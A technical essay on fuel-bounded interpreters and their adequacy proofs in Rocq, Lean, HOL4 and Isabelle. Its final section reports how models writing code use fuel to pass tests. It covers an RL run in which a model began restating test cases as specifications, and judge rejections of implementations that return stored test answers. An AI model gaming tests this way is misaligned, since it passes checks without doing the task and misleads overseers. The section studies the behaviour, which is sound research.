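An earlier version of the evaluator in Software Foundations has no option type. When the fuel runs out, it returns the empty memory, where every variable is 0, and evaluation continues from there. On `while true do skip end; Y := 3` with at least two units of fuel, it returns a memory in which Y is 3, although a real run would never reach the assignment. Becker (2023) posted a lambda-calculus interpreter with a similar problem in the Lean forum thread *(Interpreter, deBruijin style) Termination checker*. When the fuel runs out, it returns the term it is working on, so an unfinished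 term looks like an answer.

The following program adds 2 to Y for each unit in X:

```
while 1 <= X do X := X - 1; Y := Y + 2 end
```

Starting with X = 2 and Y = 0, `ceval_step` needs 4 units of fuel:

```
fuel 4: loop, X = 2, Y = 0, test true
  fuel 3: body gives X = 1, Y = 2
  fuel 3: loop, X = 1, Y = 2, test true
    fuel 2: body gives X = 0, Y = 4
    fuel 2: loop, X = 0, Y = 4, test false
            Some (X = 0, Y = 4)
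```

With 3 units, the second run of the body gets only one. The body is a sequence, which uses that unit and leaves none for its first assignment, so the whole call returns `None`. For any X of at least 1, this loop needs X + 2 units. The textbook's test function always supplies 500, which is enough for X up to 498, but the call returns `None` when X is 499.

A developer can prove the bound X + 2 for this one loop. For any program without `while`, the nesting depth of the command is a sufficient bound. Turing's result excludes only a single computable bound that works for every terminating program.

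### The two directions of the equivalence

The chapter's main theorem connects the evaluator to the relation:

```
Theorem ceval_and_ceval_step_coincide : forall c st st',
  st =[ c ]=> st' <->
  exists i, ceval_step st c i = Some st'.
```

The right-to-left direction of the equivalence is a conditional specification. If the evaluator returns `Some st'` for some amount of fuel, then the relation allows `st'` as a result. The proof, `ceval_step__ceval`, is by induction on the fuel. An evaluator that always returns `None` satisfies this direction, because it never returns `Some st'`.

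From left to right, the theorem is an adequacy lemma whose domain is the set of terminating runs. The always-`None` evaluator fails on the shortest program in the language:

```
Definition ceval_none (st : state) (c : com) (i : nat)
  : option state := None.

Lemma ceval_none_fails :
  ~ (forall c st st', st =[ c ]=> st' ->
       exists i, ceval_none st c i = Some st').
Proof.
  intros H.
  destruct (H <{ skip }> empty_st empty_st (E_Skip empty_st))
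    as [i E].
  unfold ceval_none in E. discriminate E.
Qed.
```

`E_Skip` is the rule that `skip` leaves the memory unchanged. By this rule, the run terminates, so the supposed lemma implies that the interpreter returns `Some`, but it returns `None`.

The proof for the real evaluator is by induction on the derivation. For a sequence, the induction hypotheses give amounts of fuel, i1 and i2, that are enough for the first and second commands. The evaluator passes the same fuel to both commands, so the proof uses the monotonicity lemma, `ceval_step_more`, to raise both amounts to a common value, then adds one unit for the sequence. For the loop above, this gives 4 units if the common value is the larger of the two amounts and 9 if it is their sum. Either works because the theorem only requires that some amount exists.

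Software Foundations leaves this direction, `ceval__ceval_step`, as an exercise. Until the reader solves it, its proof ends with `Admitted`, which makes Rocq accept the statement as an axiom. The equivalence theorem uses that axiom but still ends with `Qed`. In the unsolved file, the half of the theorem that rules out an evaluator that always returns `None` is therefore unproved. The chapter's worked example would still fail for `ceval_none`, because it expects `Some (2, 0, 4)` from a short program.

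Once both directions are proved, facts about the function carry over to the relation. For example, the chapter combines the equivalence with monotonicity to show that a command can't end in two different memories. The equivalence also implies that a command runs forever from `st` exactly when `ceval_step` returns `None` for every amount of fuel, so a single `None` isn't enough to prove that the command runs forever.

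The theorem is useful only if the relation correctly describes the language. If the relation had no rules, no command would end in any memory, and `ceval_none` would satisfy both directions of the equivalence. A less obvious mistake would be to leave out `E_WhileTrue` and write an evaluator that returns `None` whenever a loop test is true. The equivalence would still hold, but no loop could run its body and finish. The theorem shows only that the two definitions agree, so someone still has to read the rules or test the evaluator on real programs.

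### Timeouts, errors and values

An Imp command can't go wrong, because every variable holds a number. Programs in most languages can go wrong, for instance by evaluating `1 + true`. A type system is a set of rules that rejects such programs before they run. Type soundness is the theorem that the programs a type system accepts do not go wrong, though they may still run forever.

*Type Safety in Three Easy Lemmas* (Siek, 2013) proves this for a small language with integers, Booleans and recursive functions. The proof uses a fuelled interpreter that returns `Result v` for a value, `Stuck` for an error such as adding a Boolean, and `TimeOut` when it runs out of fuel. In the last column below, f is a function that only calls itself.

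| Fuel | `1 + 2` | `1 + true` | `f(0)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `TimeOut` | `TimeOut` | `TimeOut` |
| 1 | `TimeOut` | `TimeOut` | `TimeOut` |
| 2 | `Result 3` | `Stuck` | `TimeOut` |
| 1,000 | `Result 3` | `Stuck` | `TimeOut` |

Siek's main lemma is that, for any amount of fuel, the interpreter either times out on an expression of type T or returns a value of type T, so it never returns `Stuck`. The proof follows the interpreter case by case. For an addition, the type rules require both operands to be integers. By the induction hypothesis, each operand either times out or gives an integer. The addition times out if either operand does, and otherwise succeeds. At fuel 0 the result is `TimeOut`, which Siek counts as well-typed at every type.

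Suppose the interpreter returned `None` both for errors and for running out of fuel. The developer would have to decide whether `None` counts as well-typed. If it doesn't, the lemma is false for every program, because every program returns `None` at fuel 0. If it does, the lemma only guarantees that any value the interpreter returns has the right type. The lemma would then hold for `1 + true` even under a faulty type system that gave it the integer type, because `1 + true` returns `None` at every amount of fuel. Requiring a value at some amount of fuel wouldn't help, because `f(0)` is well-typed but never returns one.

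The three-way result avoids this, but it does not protect against an interpreter that always times out. Siek's lemma holds for such an interpreter because `TimeOut` has every type. The final type safety theorem also holds. It states that a well-typed program of integer or Boolean type either returns a constant of that type or diverges, meaning that it times out at every amount of fuel. Under this interpreter, `1 + 2` would count as diverging.

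*Type Soundness Proofs with Definitional Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2017) extended the method in Rocq to System F<:, a language with polymorphism and subtyping, and then to mutable references and exceptions. The interpreter's result type is an option inside an option. The outer option records whether the interpreter finished, and the inner one records whether it found a value or an error. Amin and Rompf were answering a common criticism that big-step proofs cannot tell errors from endless runs, and so show only that any value returned has the right type. Exceptions add a fourth outcome to timeout, error and value. The handler in `try` runs only for an exception, so a timeout can't trigger it.

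The soundness theorem assumes that the interpreter did not time out, so it holds trivially for an interpreter that always times out. Amin and Rompf also compare their interpreter with a small-step semantics, which rewrites a term one step at a time, but this comparison does not exclude such an interpreter either. Their theorem is that if a term e rewrites to e', then with some amount of fuel the interpreter's result on e corresponds to e'. In the paper, a timeout corresponds to every term, so the printed statement is already true at fuel 0, whatever the interpreter does with more. The converse does not exclude it either, because a timeout also corresponds to e itself, which e reaches in zero steps.

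The paper says it proves the first direction by induction over the rewriting steps. The printed statement would not need induction, so the statement in the Rocq files may be stronger. The interpreter returns only final results, so a timeout has to correspond to terms that still have steps to take. The gap closes if the theorem also requires a finished result whenever e' is a value.

Some interpreters need still more outcomes. The Rocq interpreter for HeapLang, the example language of the program-verification framework Iris, has separate errors for a stuck program, an unsupported operation and running out of fuel. An unsupported operation is a limitation of the interpreter, so reporting it as a mistake in the program would be misleading.

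### A clocked interpreter as the definition of the language

In *Software Foundations*, the relation defines the language and the evaluator has to match it. In 2016, Owens, Myreen and colleagues proposed in *Functional Big-step Semantics* that the fuelled interpreter itself be the definition. They called the fuel a clock and worked in HOL4, a proof assistant based on classical higher-order logic.

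Their example language, FOR, resembles a small part of C. Its interpreter subtracts one from the clock only when a `for` loop goes back to its start, because every other recursive call is on a smaller piece of the program. A loop that counts down from 2 to 0 needs a clock of 2, however complicated its body is, as long as the body contains no loops. The termination proof must therefore use both the clock and the size of the program. It would be trivial if the interpreter subtracted from the clock on every call.

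The interpreter returns `Rval` for a normal result, `Rbreak` for a `break`, `Rfail` for an error and `Rtimeout` when the clock reaches 0. With slightly simpler notation, the meaning of a whole program t is:

```
semantics t =
  if   some clock gives Rval        then Terminate
  else if every clock gives Rtimeout then Diverge
  else Crash
```

Like CompCert's `GenIter`, this function depends on every amount of fuel at once, so it is useful in proofs but does not compute. In Rocq, a developer could state the three cases as propositions, without the axioms needed to turn them into a function. By a monotonicity lemma, if a run does not time out, adding k to the clock gives the same result with k more units left over, so a program cannot terminate at one clock and crash at another.

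The definition is particularly useful for compilers, which should preserve whether a program terminates. The first phase of the example compiler rewrites every `for` loop as an endless loop with a `break`. Owens and colleagues prove that the interpreter gives the same result before and after the rewrite, from every starting state. Because the clock is part of the state and a timeout is one of the results, a single equation covers both termination and divergence.

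The compiled code may also need a longer clock than the source. Suppose a developer proves that if the source with clock c gives a result other than `Rfail`, then the target with clock c + k gives the same result for some k. Then if the source terminates, so does the target. If the source diverges, it times out at every clock d, so the target times out at d + k for some k. By monotonicity, a target run that finished at d would also finish at d + k, so the target times out at d too. Since this holds for every d, the target diverges.

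The lemma must cover source runs that time out as well as those that finish. Otherwise, a compiler could turn a program that runs forever into one that stops immediately, and the lemma would still be true.

An optimisation that saves clock ticks creates the opposite problem. In another example in the paper, a compiler replaces a function call with the function's body, which uses one tick fewer. The proof compares both programs at the same clock, so the compiler inserts a `Tick` instruction, whose only effect is to use one tick.

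Owens and colleagues also proved the first phase correct with ordinary big-step rules. That proof took 43 lines instead of 18, partly because divergence needed its own relation and its own proof. A type soundness proof for a core of the ML language took 330 lines without a clock and 200 with one. The 200-line proof also gave a stronger theorem, because it excludes errors at every clock value, and so in programs that never end, while the version without a clock covers only programs that finish.

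The risk is an interpreter that returns `Rtimeout` for everything. Every program would then count as divergent, and a compiler that turned every program into an endless loop would be correct. Owens and colleagues rule this out by proving the interpreter equivalent to relational rules, which relate a program to a result exactly when some clock gives that result and it is not a timeout. As in Imp, an interpreter that always times out fails on the simplest programs. A short test program would also expose the problem, and they note that the interpreter can run such programs if the clock starts at a very large number.

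The compiler's top-level theorem compares only whether programs terminate, diverge or crash, not the values they compute. A later version adds input and output, and its theorem also covers the characters a program reads and writes. A program that runs forever may produce endless output, so the definition of its output joins the outputs from running it with every clock, each of which extends the ones from smaller clocks.

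The method came out of CakeML, a verified compiler for a version of ML. At the time of the paper, the compiler had 12 intermediate languages, all with clocked definitions, and about 40,000 lines of proof about them. The source language still had a separate small-step definition for its type soundness proof. In *ML semantics*, a message to the project's mailing list, Owens (2016) explains that this was only a custom and that he was moving the whole system to the clocked style.

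Coinductive methods don't need fuel. Leroy and Grall describe endless runs with rules that allow infinite derivations, and Danielsson's interpreter returns a result whose answer may be delayed forever. *Big-Stop Semantics* (2025) warns that coinductive big-step definitions can behave counter-intuitively or need many more rules. It instead uses ordinary inductive rules to describe every finite prefix of a run.

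### JavaScript and WebAssembly in Rocq

JavaScript tests the approach used for Imp on a much larger language. The JSCert project wrote the core of the JavaScript standard as a relation in Rocq, also called JSCert, and built an interpreter, JSRef, which Rocq translates into OCaml. Bodin's lecture slides present the project as a continuation of the Imp material, which includes the evaluator "with fuel" (Bodin, in *JSCert*).

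JSRef's correctness theorem goes in only one direction, from a result that JSRef returns for a program to the fact that JSCert's rules allow that result. Like `ceval_step__ceval`, it guarantees that running out of fuel never produces a wrong answer. It does not provide a sufficient amount of fuel for any program, and an interpreter that never returned a result would satisfy it.

Tests supply evidence for the other direction. According to *A Trusted Mechanised JavaScript Specification*, the developers tested JSRef with test262, the official conformance suite for JavaScript. An interpreter that ran out of fuel on everything would fail these tests. The tests also check whether the Rocq rules match the standard, which no proof about JSRef and JSCert could establish because the standard is written in English. In *A Trusted Mechanised Specification of JavaScript*, Gardner, Smith and colleagues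 (2015) describe the project's method for establishing trust as a close match with the standard's text, a proof and a test suite.

The proof does not cover the whole interpreter. JSCert's project page, *A Coq specification of ECMAScript 5 (JavaScript) with verified reference interpreter*, notes that correctness is still unproved for some built-in libraries. It also reproduces a warning from Rocq that the translation to OCaml relies on several axioms, and that an invalid axiom could make the resulting code incorrect or non-terminating. A proof of the missing direction would have to exclude any feature that JSRef does not implement, because the rules would allow a result that the interpreter would not produce.

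WebAssembly, a low-level language that all major browsers run, has a standard written as formal rules. WasmRef-Isabelle, a verified interpreter for it, has the same kind of conditional theorem, proved in Isabelle. If the interpreter terminates without crashing, its result agrees with the standard. Trela notes in a set of slides that the theorem does not guarantee that the interpreter won't crash. The developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, use WasmRef-Isabelle in automated tests that run their own code on randomly generated programs.

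The Rocq development, WasmCert-Coq, has an interpreter that performs one step at a time, which makes a stronger theorem possible. Whether a whole program finishes is undecidable, but a single step always finishes, so a developer can prove that each step gives a useful result without bounding the length of the run. For well-typed programs this property is called progress, meaning that the program either has finished or can take another step. Rao, Radziuk and colleagues (2025), in *Progressful Interpreters for Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, put both progress and the guarantee that every step follows the language's rules into the interpreter's type, so a step function that always gave up would not have that type.

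They first obtained an interpreter for WebAssembly 1.0 directly from a proof of progress, but it ran slowly. The version they wrote by hand allows several optimisations, and Rocq removes the proofs when it translates the code. While extending it to WebAssembly 2.0, they found and corrected several errors in the draft standard's type system.

Progress does not imply that a program finishes, and it does not cover the code that reads WebAssembly files before the first step. Rao (2025), in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, therefore also ran the interpreter on the official WebAssembly test suite, and reports bugs found in testing.

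## Developments that proved their fuel sufficient

Matching a regular expression against a finite string should always end, unlike running an arbitrary JavaScript program. JSCert did not cover the chapter of the JavaScript standard that defines this matching. In *A Coq Mechanization of JavaScript Regular Expression Semantics*, De Santo, Barrière and Pit-Claudel (2024) translated that chapter, about 33 pages of pseudocode, into Rocq and proved that the fuel they supply never runs out.

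### Repetition in JavaScript regular expressions

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern for text. For example, `a*` matches any number of a's, and `a{2,}` matches at least two. The standard turns a regex into a matcher, a function that takes a position in the string and a continuation. The continuation is a function that matches the rest of the regex.

Most functions in the chapter recurse on the regex itself, so Rocq accepts them. The main exception is `RepeatMatcher`, which handles repetition. (A few functions through which programs call the matcher also fail the check.) `RepeatMatcher` calls itself with the same pattern at whatever position the pattern's own matcher has reached, so no argument gets structurally smaller. The following version leaves out capture groups, upper limits and lazy repetition:

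```
Fixpoint repeat (m : Matcher) (min : nat) (x : State)
    (c : Continuation) (n : nat) : Result :=
  match n with
  | 0 => OutOfFuel
  | S n' =>
      let d := fun y =>
        if (min =? 0) && (endIndex y =? endIndex x)
        then Success mismatch
        else repeat m (min - 1) y c n' in
      if min =? 0 then
        match m x d with
        | Success mismatch => c x
        | r => r
        end
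      else m x d
  end.
```

Here `m` matches the pattern once, `min` is the number of repetitions still required, and `endIndex` is the position in the string. The result type has three cases: `Success`, `Failure` for a failed assertion, and `OutOfFuel`. If the regex does not match, the result is `Success mismatch`, so callers can't confuse a mismatch with running out of fuel.

The test inside `d` rejects an optional repetition that reads no characters. Without it, `(a*)*` would keep matching the empty string at the end of the text, and no amount of fuel would be enough.

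De Santo and colleagues start `RepeatMatcher` with this much fuel:

```
min + remainingChars x + 1
```

For `a*` on "aa" this gives 3 units:

```
fuel 3: position 0, reads an a
fuel 2: position 1, reads an a
fuel 1: position 2, no a left, continues with the rest
```

Every repetition either lowers `min` or reads at least one character, and the extra unit is for the last call. A developer who left `min` out of the starting fuel would still get the right answer on most regexes, because required repetitions usually read characters too. But on "a", `(a?){3,}` would start with 2 units and run out, because its second and third required repetitions match the empty string.

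The bound is correct only if the inner matcher never moves backwards. De Santo and colleagues prove this by induction on the regex, as part of a property they call the matcher invariant. A matcher either returns `mismatch` or returns the result of calling its continuation at the same position or a later one. (Some patterns read the string from right to left, so the full version of the invariant takes the direction as a parameter.)

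The invariant also implies that matching a whole regex never runs out of fuel. At the top level, the continuation always succeeds. The matcher returns either `mismatch` or that continuation's result, so it can never return `OutOfFuel` or `Failure`. The developers first proved termination and the absence of failures separately, and later found that both follow from this one property.

The termination theorem assumes that the regex passes the standard's early checks and that compiling it into a matcher succeeds. A separate theorem shows that compilation succeeds for every regex that passes those checks, so the termination theorem is not vacuously true because of compilation always failing.

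A matcher that always returned `mismatch` would still satisfy the invariant and both theorems. The evidence against such a mistake comes from tests and from the translation, which sets each line of Rocq beside the corresponding line of the standard. The extracted code passed 495 of the 498 core regex tests in the official JavaScript suite. The other three timed out because they perform billions of comparisons, which a limit on recursion does not prevent.

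### A polynomial bound for the whole match

In this matcher, each repetition gets fresh fuel whenever matching reaches it, but a proof about memory use needs a single bound on the depth of the whole computation. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching, in Rocq* (2026) uses such a bound to show that regex matching is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Its matcher consumes one unit of fuel per nested call, so the fuel limits the height of the call stack. Memory use is polynomial if both this height and the size of each stack frame are polynomial.

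Barrière and colleagues had already proved a fuel bound for the semantics that the paper builds on. For `r*` on a string of length s, they add 2 to the bound for `r` and multiply the result by s + 1. This bound is enough to prove termination, but it grows exponentially with the number of nested stars because each one multiplies it again.

The newer bound uses the fact that nested stars share the characters they read. On "aa", the inner star of `a**` may read both letters during one repetition of the outer star, leaving no characters for another outer repetition. The innermost pattern can start at most s + 1 optional repetitions, however many stars surround it.

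The formula gives each regex a size. A single character has size 1, a star adds 3, and a sequence or a choice adds 1 to the sizes of its two parts. During matching, the algorithm keeps a list of what it still has to match. When it begins an optional repetition, it adds a check that the repetition reads something, and these checks divide the list into chunks. For regexes that do not inspect the surrounding text, the fuel is:

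```
  cost of all chunks except the last
+ number of checks
+ size of the last chunk * (characters left + p)
```

p is 1 if the position has already moved far enough to pass every check, and 0 otherwise. The cost of a chunk is the sum of the sizes in it, except that a star at its front counts as 1 when matching can skip it. For `a*`, which has size 4, one path through the match on "aa" gives:

| Still to match | Text left | Fuel |
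|---|---|---|
| `a*` | aa | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| `a`, check, `a*` | aa | 1 + 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 |
| check, `a*` | a | 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 |
| `a*` | a | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| `a`, check, `a*` | a | 1 + 1 + 4 × 1 = 6 |
| check, `a*` | none | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 |
| `a*` | none | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| nothing | none | 0 |

The paper's general formula omits the 1 for the last check, but the worked example includes it. Without the 1, the fuel would stay at 8 when the first check passes, even though the proof needs it to decrease at every call.

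The paper proves in Rocq that the measure always falls, so 13 units of fuel are enough here, though the match uses only 8. The hardest part is to justify multiplying only the last chunk by the length of the text, which the paper does by proving that every earlier chunk is smaller than the repeated pattern that follows it.

A simpler bound covers every regex r and string s, including patterns that inspect the surrounding text:

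```
1 + (1 + |s|) * (|r| + |r|^2)
```

For `a*` on "aa", this gives 61. With ten nested stars around the `a`, it gives 2,977, while the older formula gives 236,193 if a single character counts as 1 unit.

The bound is polynomial in a size that counts required repetitions as if they were written out, so `a{1000,}` has size 4,004 although it is eight characters long. The Rocq proof covers recursion depth and data size. The final step to PSPACE, which refers to Turing machines, is proved on paper.

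### A search with two reasons to return None

Prosa is a Rocq library for proving that real-time systems meet their deadlines. One of its files, Prosa's *Fixpoint Search*, looks for a fixed point of a function f, which is a number x with f x = x. In slightly different notation, the search is:

```
Fixpoint find_fixpoint_from (f : nat -> nat) (x h fuel : nat)
    : option nat :=
  match fuel with
  | 0 => None
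  | S fuel' =>
      if f x =? x then Some x
      else if f x <=? h then find_fixpoint_from f (f x) h fuel'
      else None
  end.
```

Definition find_fixpoint (f : nat -> nat) (h : nat) :=
  find_fixpoint_from f 1 h h.
```

The function returns `None` when the fuel runs out, and also when the next value exceeds the horizon h.

Fixed points of this kind occur in response-time analysis. Suppose a task needs 4 ms of processor time, and a more urgent task takes 2 ms out of every 5. If the first task finishes after R ms, R is 4 plus 2 for each time the urgent task has started, so f R is 4 + 2⌈R/5⌉. With horizon 10, the search goes from 1 to 6 to 8 and returns `Some 8`. With only 2 units of fuel it would return `None`, the same result as for a task that could not finish in time.

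Prosa proves that any result the search returns is a fixed point, with no assumption about f. If f is monotone and f 1 is positive, the result is also the least positive fixed point. Both theorems assume that the search returned `Some`. The lemma about `None` is:

```
forall s fuel,
  s <= f s -> h - s <= fuel ->
  find_fixpoint_from f s h fuel = None ->
  forall x, s <= x < h -> x <> f x
```

The proof is a short induction on the fuel. Because f is monotone, there is no fixed point between x and f x, so the search can jump from x to f x without missing any. Each jump moves up by at least 1, so h − s units of fuel are enough. As a corollary, if `find_fixpoint` returns `None`, there is no positive fixed point below h.

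A comment in the file describes the search as finding a fixed point "no larger than" h, but the lemma excludes only values below h. With only h − s units of fuel, the search can miss a fixed point at h. Suppose f adds 1 to every number below 5 and maps 5 to itself. Starting from 1 with horizon 5 and 4 units, the search reaches 5 with no fuel left and returns `None`. `find_fixpoint` supplies 5 units and finds the fixed point. In general, its extra unit means that `None` rules out fixed points up to and including h, although the file does not prove this. A developer who wants to rule out response times up to and including a deadline can use the existing corollary with a horizon one higher.

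A test that accepts a task only when the search returns `Some` is safe without the lemma about `None`. At worst, it rejects systems that would have met their deadlines. The lemma is needed when a rejection must mean that the analysis found no acceptable response time, for example when an engineer buys a faster processor because of the rejection.

The file also defines functions that search for the largest fixed point over a set of cases and return `None` if the search fails in any case. One version also returns `None` when the set is empty. The theorems about these functions assume that they return `Some`, so a developer who wants to draw a conclusion from `None` needs additional proofs.

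### Checkers that QuickChick derives

QuickChick is a tool for testing Rocq developments on random inputs. Paraskevopoulou, Eline and Lampropoulos (2022), in *Computing Correctly with Inductive Relations*, extended it to turn relations into programs. Given the rules of a relation, the tool derives a checker that tests whether the relation holds, together with proofs that the checker is sound and complete. The checker takes fuel and returns an `option bool`. For a relation P, the main properties of such a checker are monotonicity and these two:

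```
sound:     forall n x, check n x = Some true -> P x

complete:  forall x, P x -> exists n, check n x = Some true
```

A checker that always returns `None` is sound and monotone. It is not complete if P holds for any x.

Completeness and monotonicity together make `Some false` reliable, although none of the three properties directly describes it. If P x is true, a complete checker returns `Some true` with some amount of fuel, and a monotone one then can't return `Some false` for the same input with any other amount. Without monotonicity, a checker could return `Some false` with 1 unit of fuel and `Some true` with 4, and still be sound and complete.

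A direct proof that `Some false` is always correct would not rule out a checker that always returns `None` either. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) verifies a program that decides whether two expressions are equal up to computation. It proves that both positive and negative answers are correct, notes that "the nowhere-defined function is sound" in both senses, and adds a completeness theorem.

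A derived checker's completeness covers only cases where the relation holds. The checker is a semi-decision procedure, so it can confirm every true case but may never reject a false one. For example, a checker that follows the rules of Imp's relation returns `None` on `while true do skip end` with any amount of fuel, whatever the proposed final memory. Turing's result rules out a checker that rejects every false case of this relation.

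Paraskevopoulou and colleagues report that their method handles most cases of interest, judging by the relations in the Software Foundations series. The tool also derives the proofs, so a developer gets completeness without writing a separate fuel argument for each relation.

### Fuel in random generators

QuickChick can also derive random generators, which produce inputs that satisfy a relation. In *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) describe several problems that fuel causes in these generators, and they consider its effect on probabilities the most serious. Fuel also adds code unrelated to the data, requires users to choose an amount of fuel and handle failures, and makes proofs deal with termination and correctness together.

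One of their generators picks two numbers from 5 to 10 and tries again until the first is no larger than the second. Of the 36 possible pairs, 21 qualify, so without a limit on attempts each valid pair has probability 1/21. With a limit of n attempts, the generator fails with probability (5/12)^n, and with one attempt each valid pair has probability 1/36. The valid pairs are still equally likely among the runs that return `Some`.

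For generators of nested data, discarding the failed runs does not restore the original distribution. Another example in the paper generates heaps, which are trees whose values never decrease on the way down. The generator returns an empty heap half the time, and otherwise picks a value and generates two smaller heaps. In the version with fuel, each level uses one unit:

| Fuel | Runs that fail | Empty heaps among the rest |
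|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 30.5% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 13.9% | 58.1% |
| no limit | 0% | 50% |

Deep heaps need more fuel than shallow ones, so the fuel limit removes them first. Each attempt at a pair, by contrast, has the same chances as the last. A soundness theorem would not reveal the bias, because every heap the generator returns is valid.

No fixed amount of fuel is enough for every run of the heap generator, because the random choices can always produce a deeper tree. Ng and colleagues prove that the version without a fuel limit stops with probability 1 but has infinite expected cost. Their Lean library, Basalt, lets such generators run without fuel. It treats a generator as a probability distribution whose total may be less than 1, where the shortfall is the probability that a run never ends. A proof that the total equals 1 replaces the adequacy lemma.

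Generators from Specimen, a version of QuickChick for Lean, still use fuel in this library. Their soundness theorem covers only successful runs, so the case of zero fuel is trivial, as it was for `gcd_f`. For one application, generating schemas for the access-policy language Cedar, Ng and colleagues also prove that the generator succeeds with probability 1 at every recursion limit, provided that its budget for kinds of request is at least 1. They also prove that no generated schema exceeds this budget, but that would be true even if the generator always failed.

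### Comparing the proofs

The amount of work varied widely:

| Function | What the fuel depends on | What the proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| `RepeatMatcher` | required repetitions and characters left | an invariant for every kind of regex |
| PSPACE matcher | sizes of the regex and the string | a measure that falls at every call |
| `find_fixpoint` | the horizon | a monotone function and a short induction |
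| Derived checkers | the case to confirm, with no general formula | a completeness proof, which the tool derives |
| Heap generator | random choices, with no sufficient amount | a probability argument |

For `RepeatMatcher`, the arithmetic is almost as simple as for gcd, but the termination and safety proofs take 1,392 lines of Rocq, compared with 1,810 for the translated standard. Most of the difficulty is in showing that a matcher built from an arbitrary regex makes progress. The proof checks the standard as well as the fuel, because if a mistake in the pseudocode had allowed endless matching, the theorem would have been false.

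The proof for `find_fixpoint`, the easiest in the table, may also be the one whose absence would be hardest to notice. With too little fuel, the function would return `None`, and the system would appear to the engineer to miss its deadlines. If `RepeatMatcher` had too little fuel, some regex would eventually produce `OutOfFuel`, which nobody could mistake for an ordinary result. For the PSPACE matcher, Barrière and colleagues' bound already guaranteed an answer, so the additional work was needed only for the claim about memory.

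## How often model-written code uses fuel, and with what result

The developers in the previous section proved that their fuel was sufficient because they wanted theorems about every input. A language model usually only has to produce code that compiles and passes some tests. In one large Lean project, a model reviewed 3,667 implementations that had passed their tests and rejected 270 for relying on fuel. The Rocq studies discussed below give no comparable count.

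### Why a repair loop favours fuel

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools such as a compiler. It writes a definition, compiles it, reads the error and edits the code until the error goes away. Then it runs the tests.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for testing models, includes a variant of the Fibonacci sequence called fib4. The sequence starts 0, 0, 2, 0, and each later number is the sum of the four before it. An agent's first attempt in Rocq might look like this (the code in this example is invented):

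```
Fail Fixpoint fib4 (n : nat) : nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 | 1 | 3 => 0
  | 2 => 2
  | _ => fib4 (n - 1) + fib4 (n - 2)
       + fib4 (n - 3) + fib4 (n - 4)
  end.
```

Rocq reports that the recursive definition "is ill-formed". The function always terminates, but the library's subtraction can return its first argument unchanged, so the guard condition does not accept `n - 1` as a smaller part of n.

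The best repair changes only the last case:

```
  | S (S (S (S m as a) as b) as c) =>
      fib4 c + fib4 b + fib4 a + fib4 m
```

Here c, b, a and m are n − 1, n − 2, n − 3 and n − 4, and each is literally a part of n. To find this repair, the agent has to understand why Rocq rejected the definition. The repair also does not carry over to functions such as merge sort. Adding fuel works for almost any function:

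```
Fixpoint fib4_f (fuel n : nat) : option nat :=
  match fuel with
  | 0 => None
  | S k =>
      match n with
      | 0 | 1 | 3 => Some 0
      | 2 => Some 2
      | _ =>
          match fib4_f k (n - 1), fib4_f k (n - 2),
                fib4_f k (n - 3), fib4_f k (n - 4) with
          | Some a, Some b, Some c, Some d => Some (a + b + c + d)
          | _, _, _, _ => None
          end
      end
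  end.
```

Definition fib4_run (n : nat) : option nat := fib4_f 10 n.
```

The error disappears at once, and tests on 5, 8, 10 and 12 pass, returning 4, 28, 104 and 386. For n ≥ 4, the function needs n − 2 units of fuel, so 10 units are enough up to n = 12. `fib4_run 13` returns `None`, but nothing in the loop would lead the agent to test that input.

This account of why models choose fuel is inferred from how such loops work. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Lean count, recorded how often the model used fuel but did not measure why. It did find that more repair rounds dealt with proof obligations, a category that includes termination, than with failed tests (10.0% and 3.1% of 3,852 rounds).

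In one of their experiments, they trained a model to write specifications and implementations. One run gave the full reward to any output that passed its tests, without a second model to judge quality, and the model began to restate the given test cases as the specification. Specifications that contained the answer rose from 1.9% of evaluation samples at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. The experiment did not track fuel, but a fuelled function that is correct only on small inputs would also have earned the full reward in that run.

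### The count from AuxSpec

AuxSpec is a collection of 3,037 programming problems from the website LeetCode, each with a specification and an implementation in Lean. Language models did nearly all the work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned each algorithm, Kimi-K3 wrote and repaired the code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted as judge.

On average, three tests per problem ran the implementation, and the model could see them while it wrote the code. Wang and colleagues excluded any test with a list or string longer than 128 items because Lean would have taken too long to compile it. A function that runs out of fuel on long inputs could therefore pass easily, so they had the judge read every implementation that passed. It rejected 717 of 3,667, or 19.6%.

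| Reason for rejection | Implementations rejected | Problems that kept a rejected implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel argument | 270 | 89 |
| Too slow for the allowed inputs | 234 | 27 |
| Repeats the specification's own computation | 198 | 12 |
| Returns stored answers to the tests | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 717 | 133 |

The last column counts problems that kept a rejected implementation, because after two retries the process accepted an implementation even if the judge still objected. Fuel accounts for 38% of the rejections but 67% of these problems, so it seems to have been harder to remove than the other faults. About 3% of the finished problems have an implementation that the judge rejected for fuel.

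The 270 rejections are about 7% of the implementations examined. The process discouraged fuel, since the planning model had to name the quantity that the recursion uses up, and the published prompt rules out a number "carried along so the recursion has something to count down". The 7% is therefore not the rate for a model without such instructions, which might use fuel more often. Several of the 270 rejected implementations can also come from the same problem.

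Most of the problems probably did not need fuel. To compare planning models, Wang and colleagues chose 30 problems whose earlier implementations had relied on it. Of these, 26 were hard, although hard problems make up only a quarter of the collection. Three models each planned all 30, and 79 of the 90 plans were readable. The judge found only three that relied on a counter for termination. However, a plan is easier to write than a function that Lean accepts, and a model may still add fuel when a termination proof fails. The count of three is also uncertain, because a second judge marked five plans and the two judges agreed on only one.

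### Risk and failure

Wang and colleagues rejected fuel because it can hide an endless computation on inputs that the tests do not reach. The judge was instructed to report any fuel argument and whether the fuel could run out on an allowed input. A judge following these instructions would report `gcd_f` with b + 1 units of fuel, although that amount is always enough. The count of 270 therefore measures how often the code carried a risk, and some of those functions may be correct on every input.

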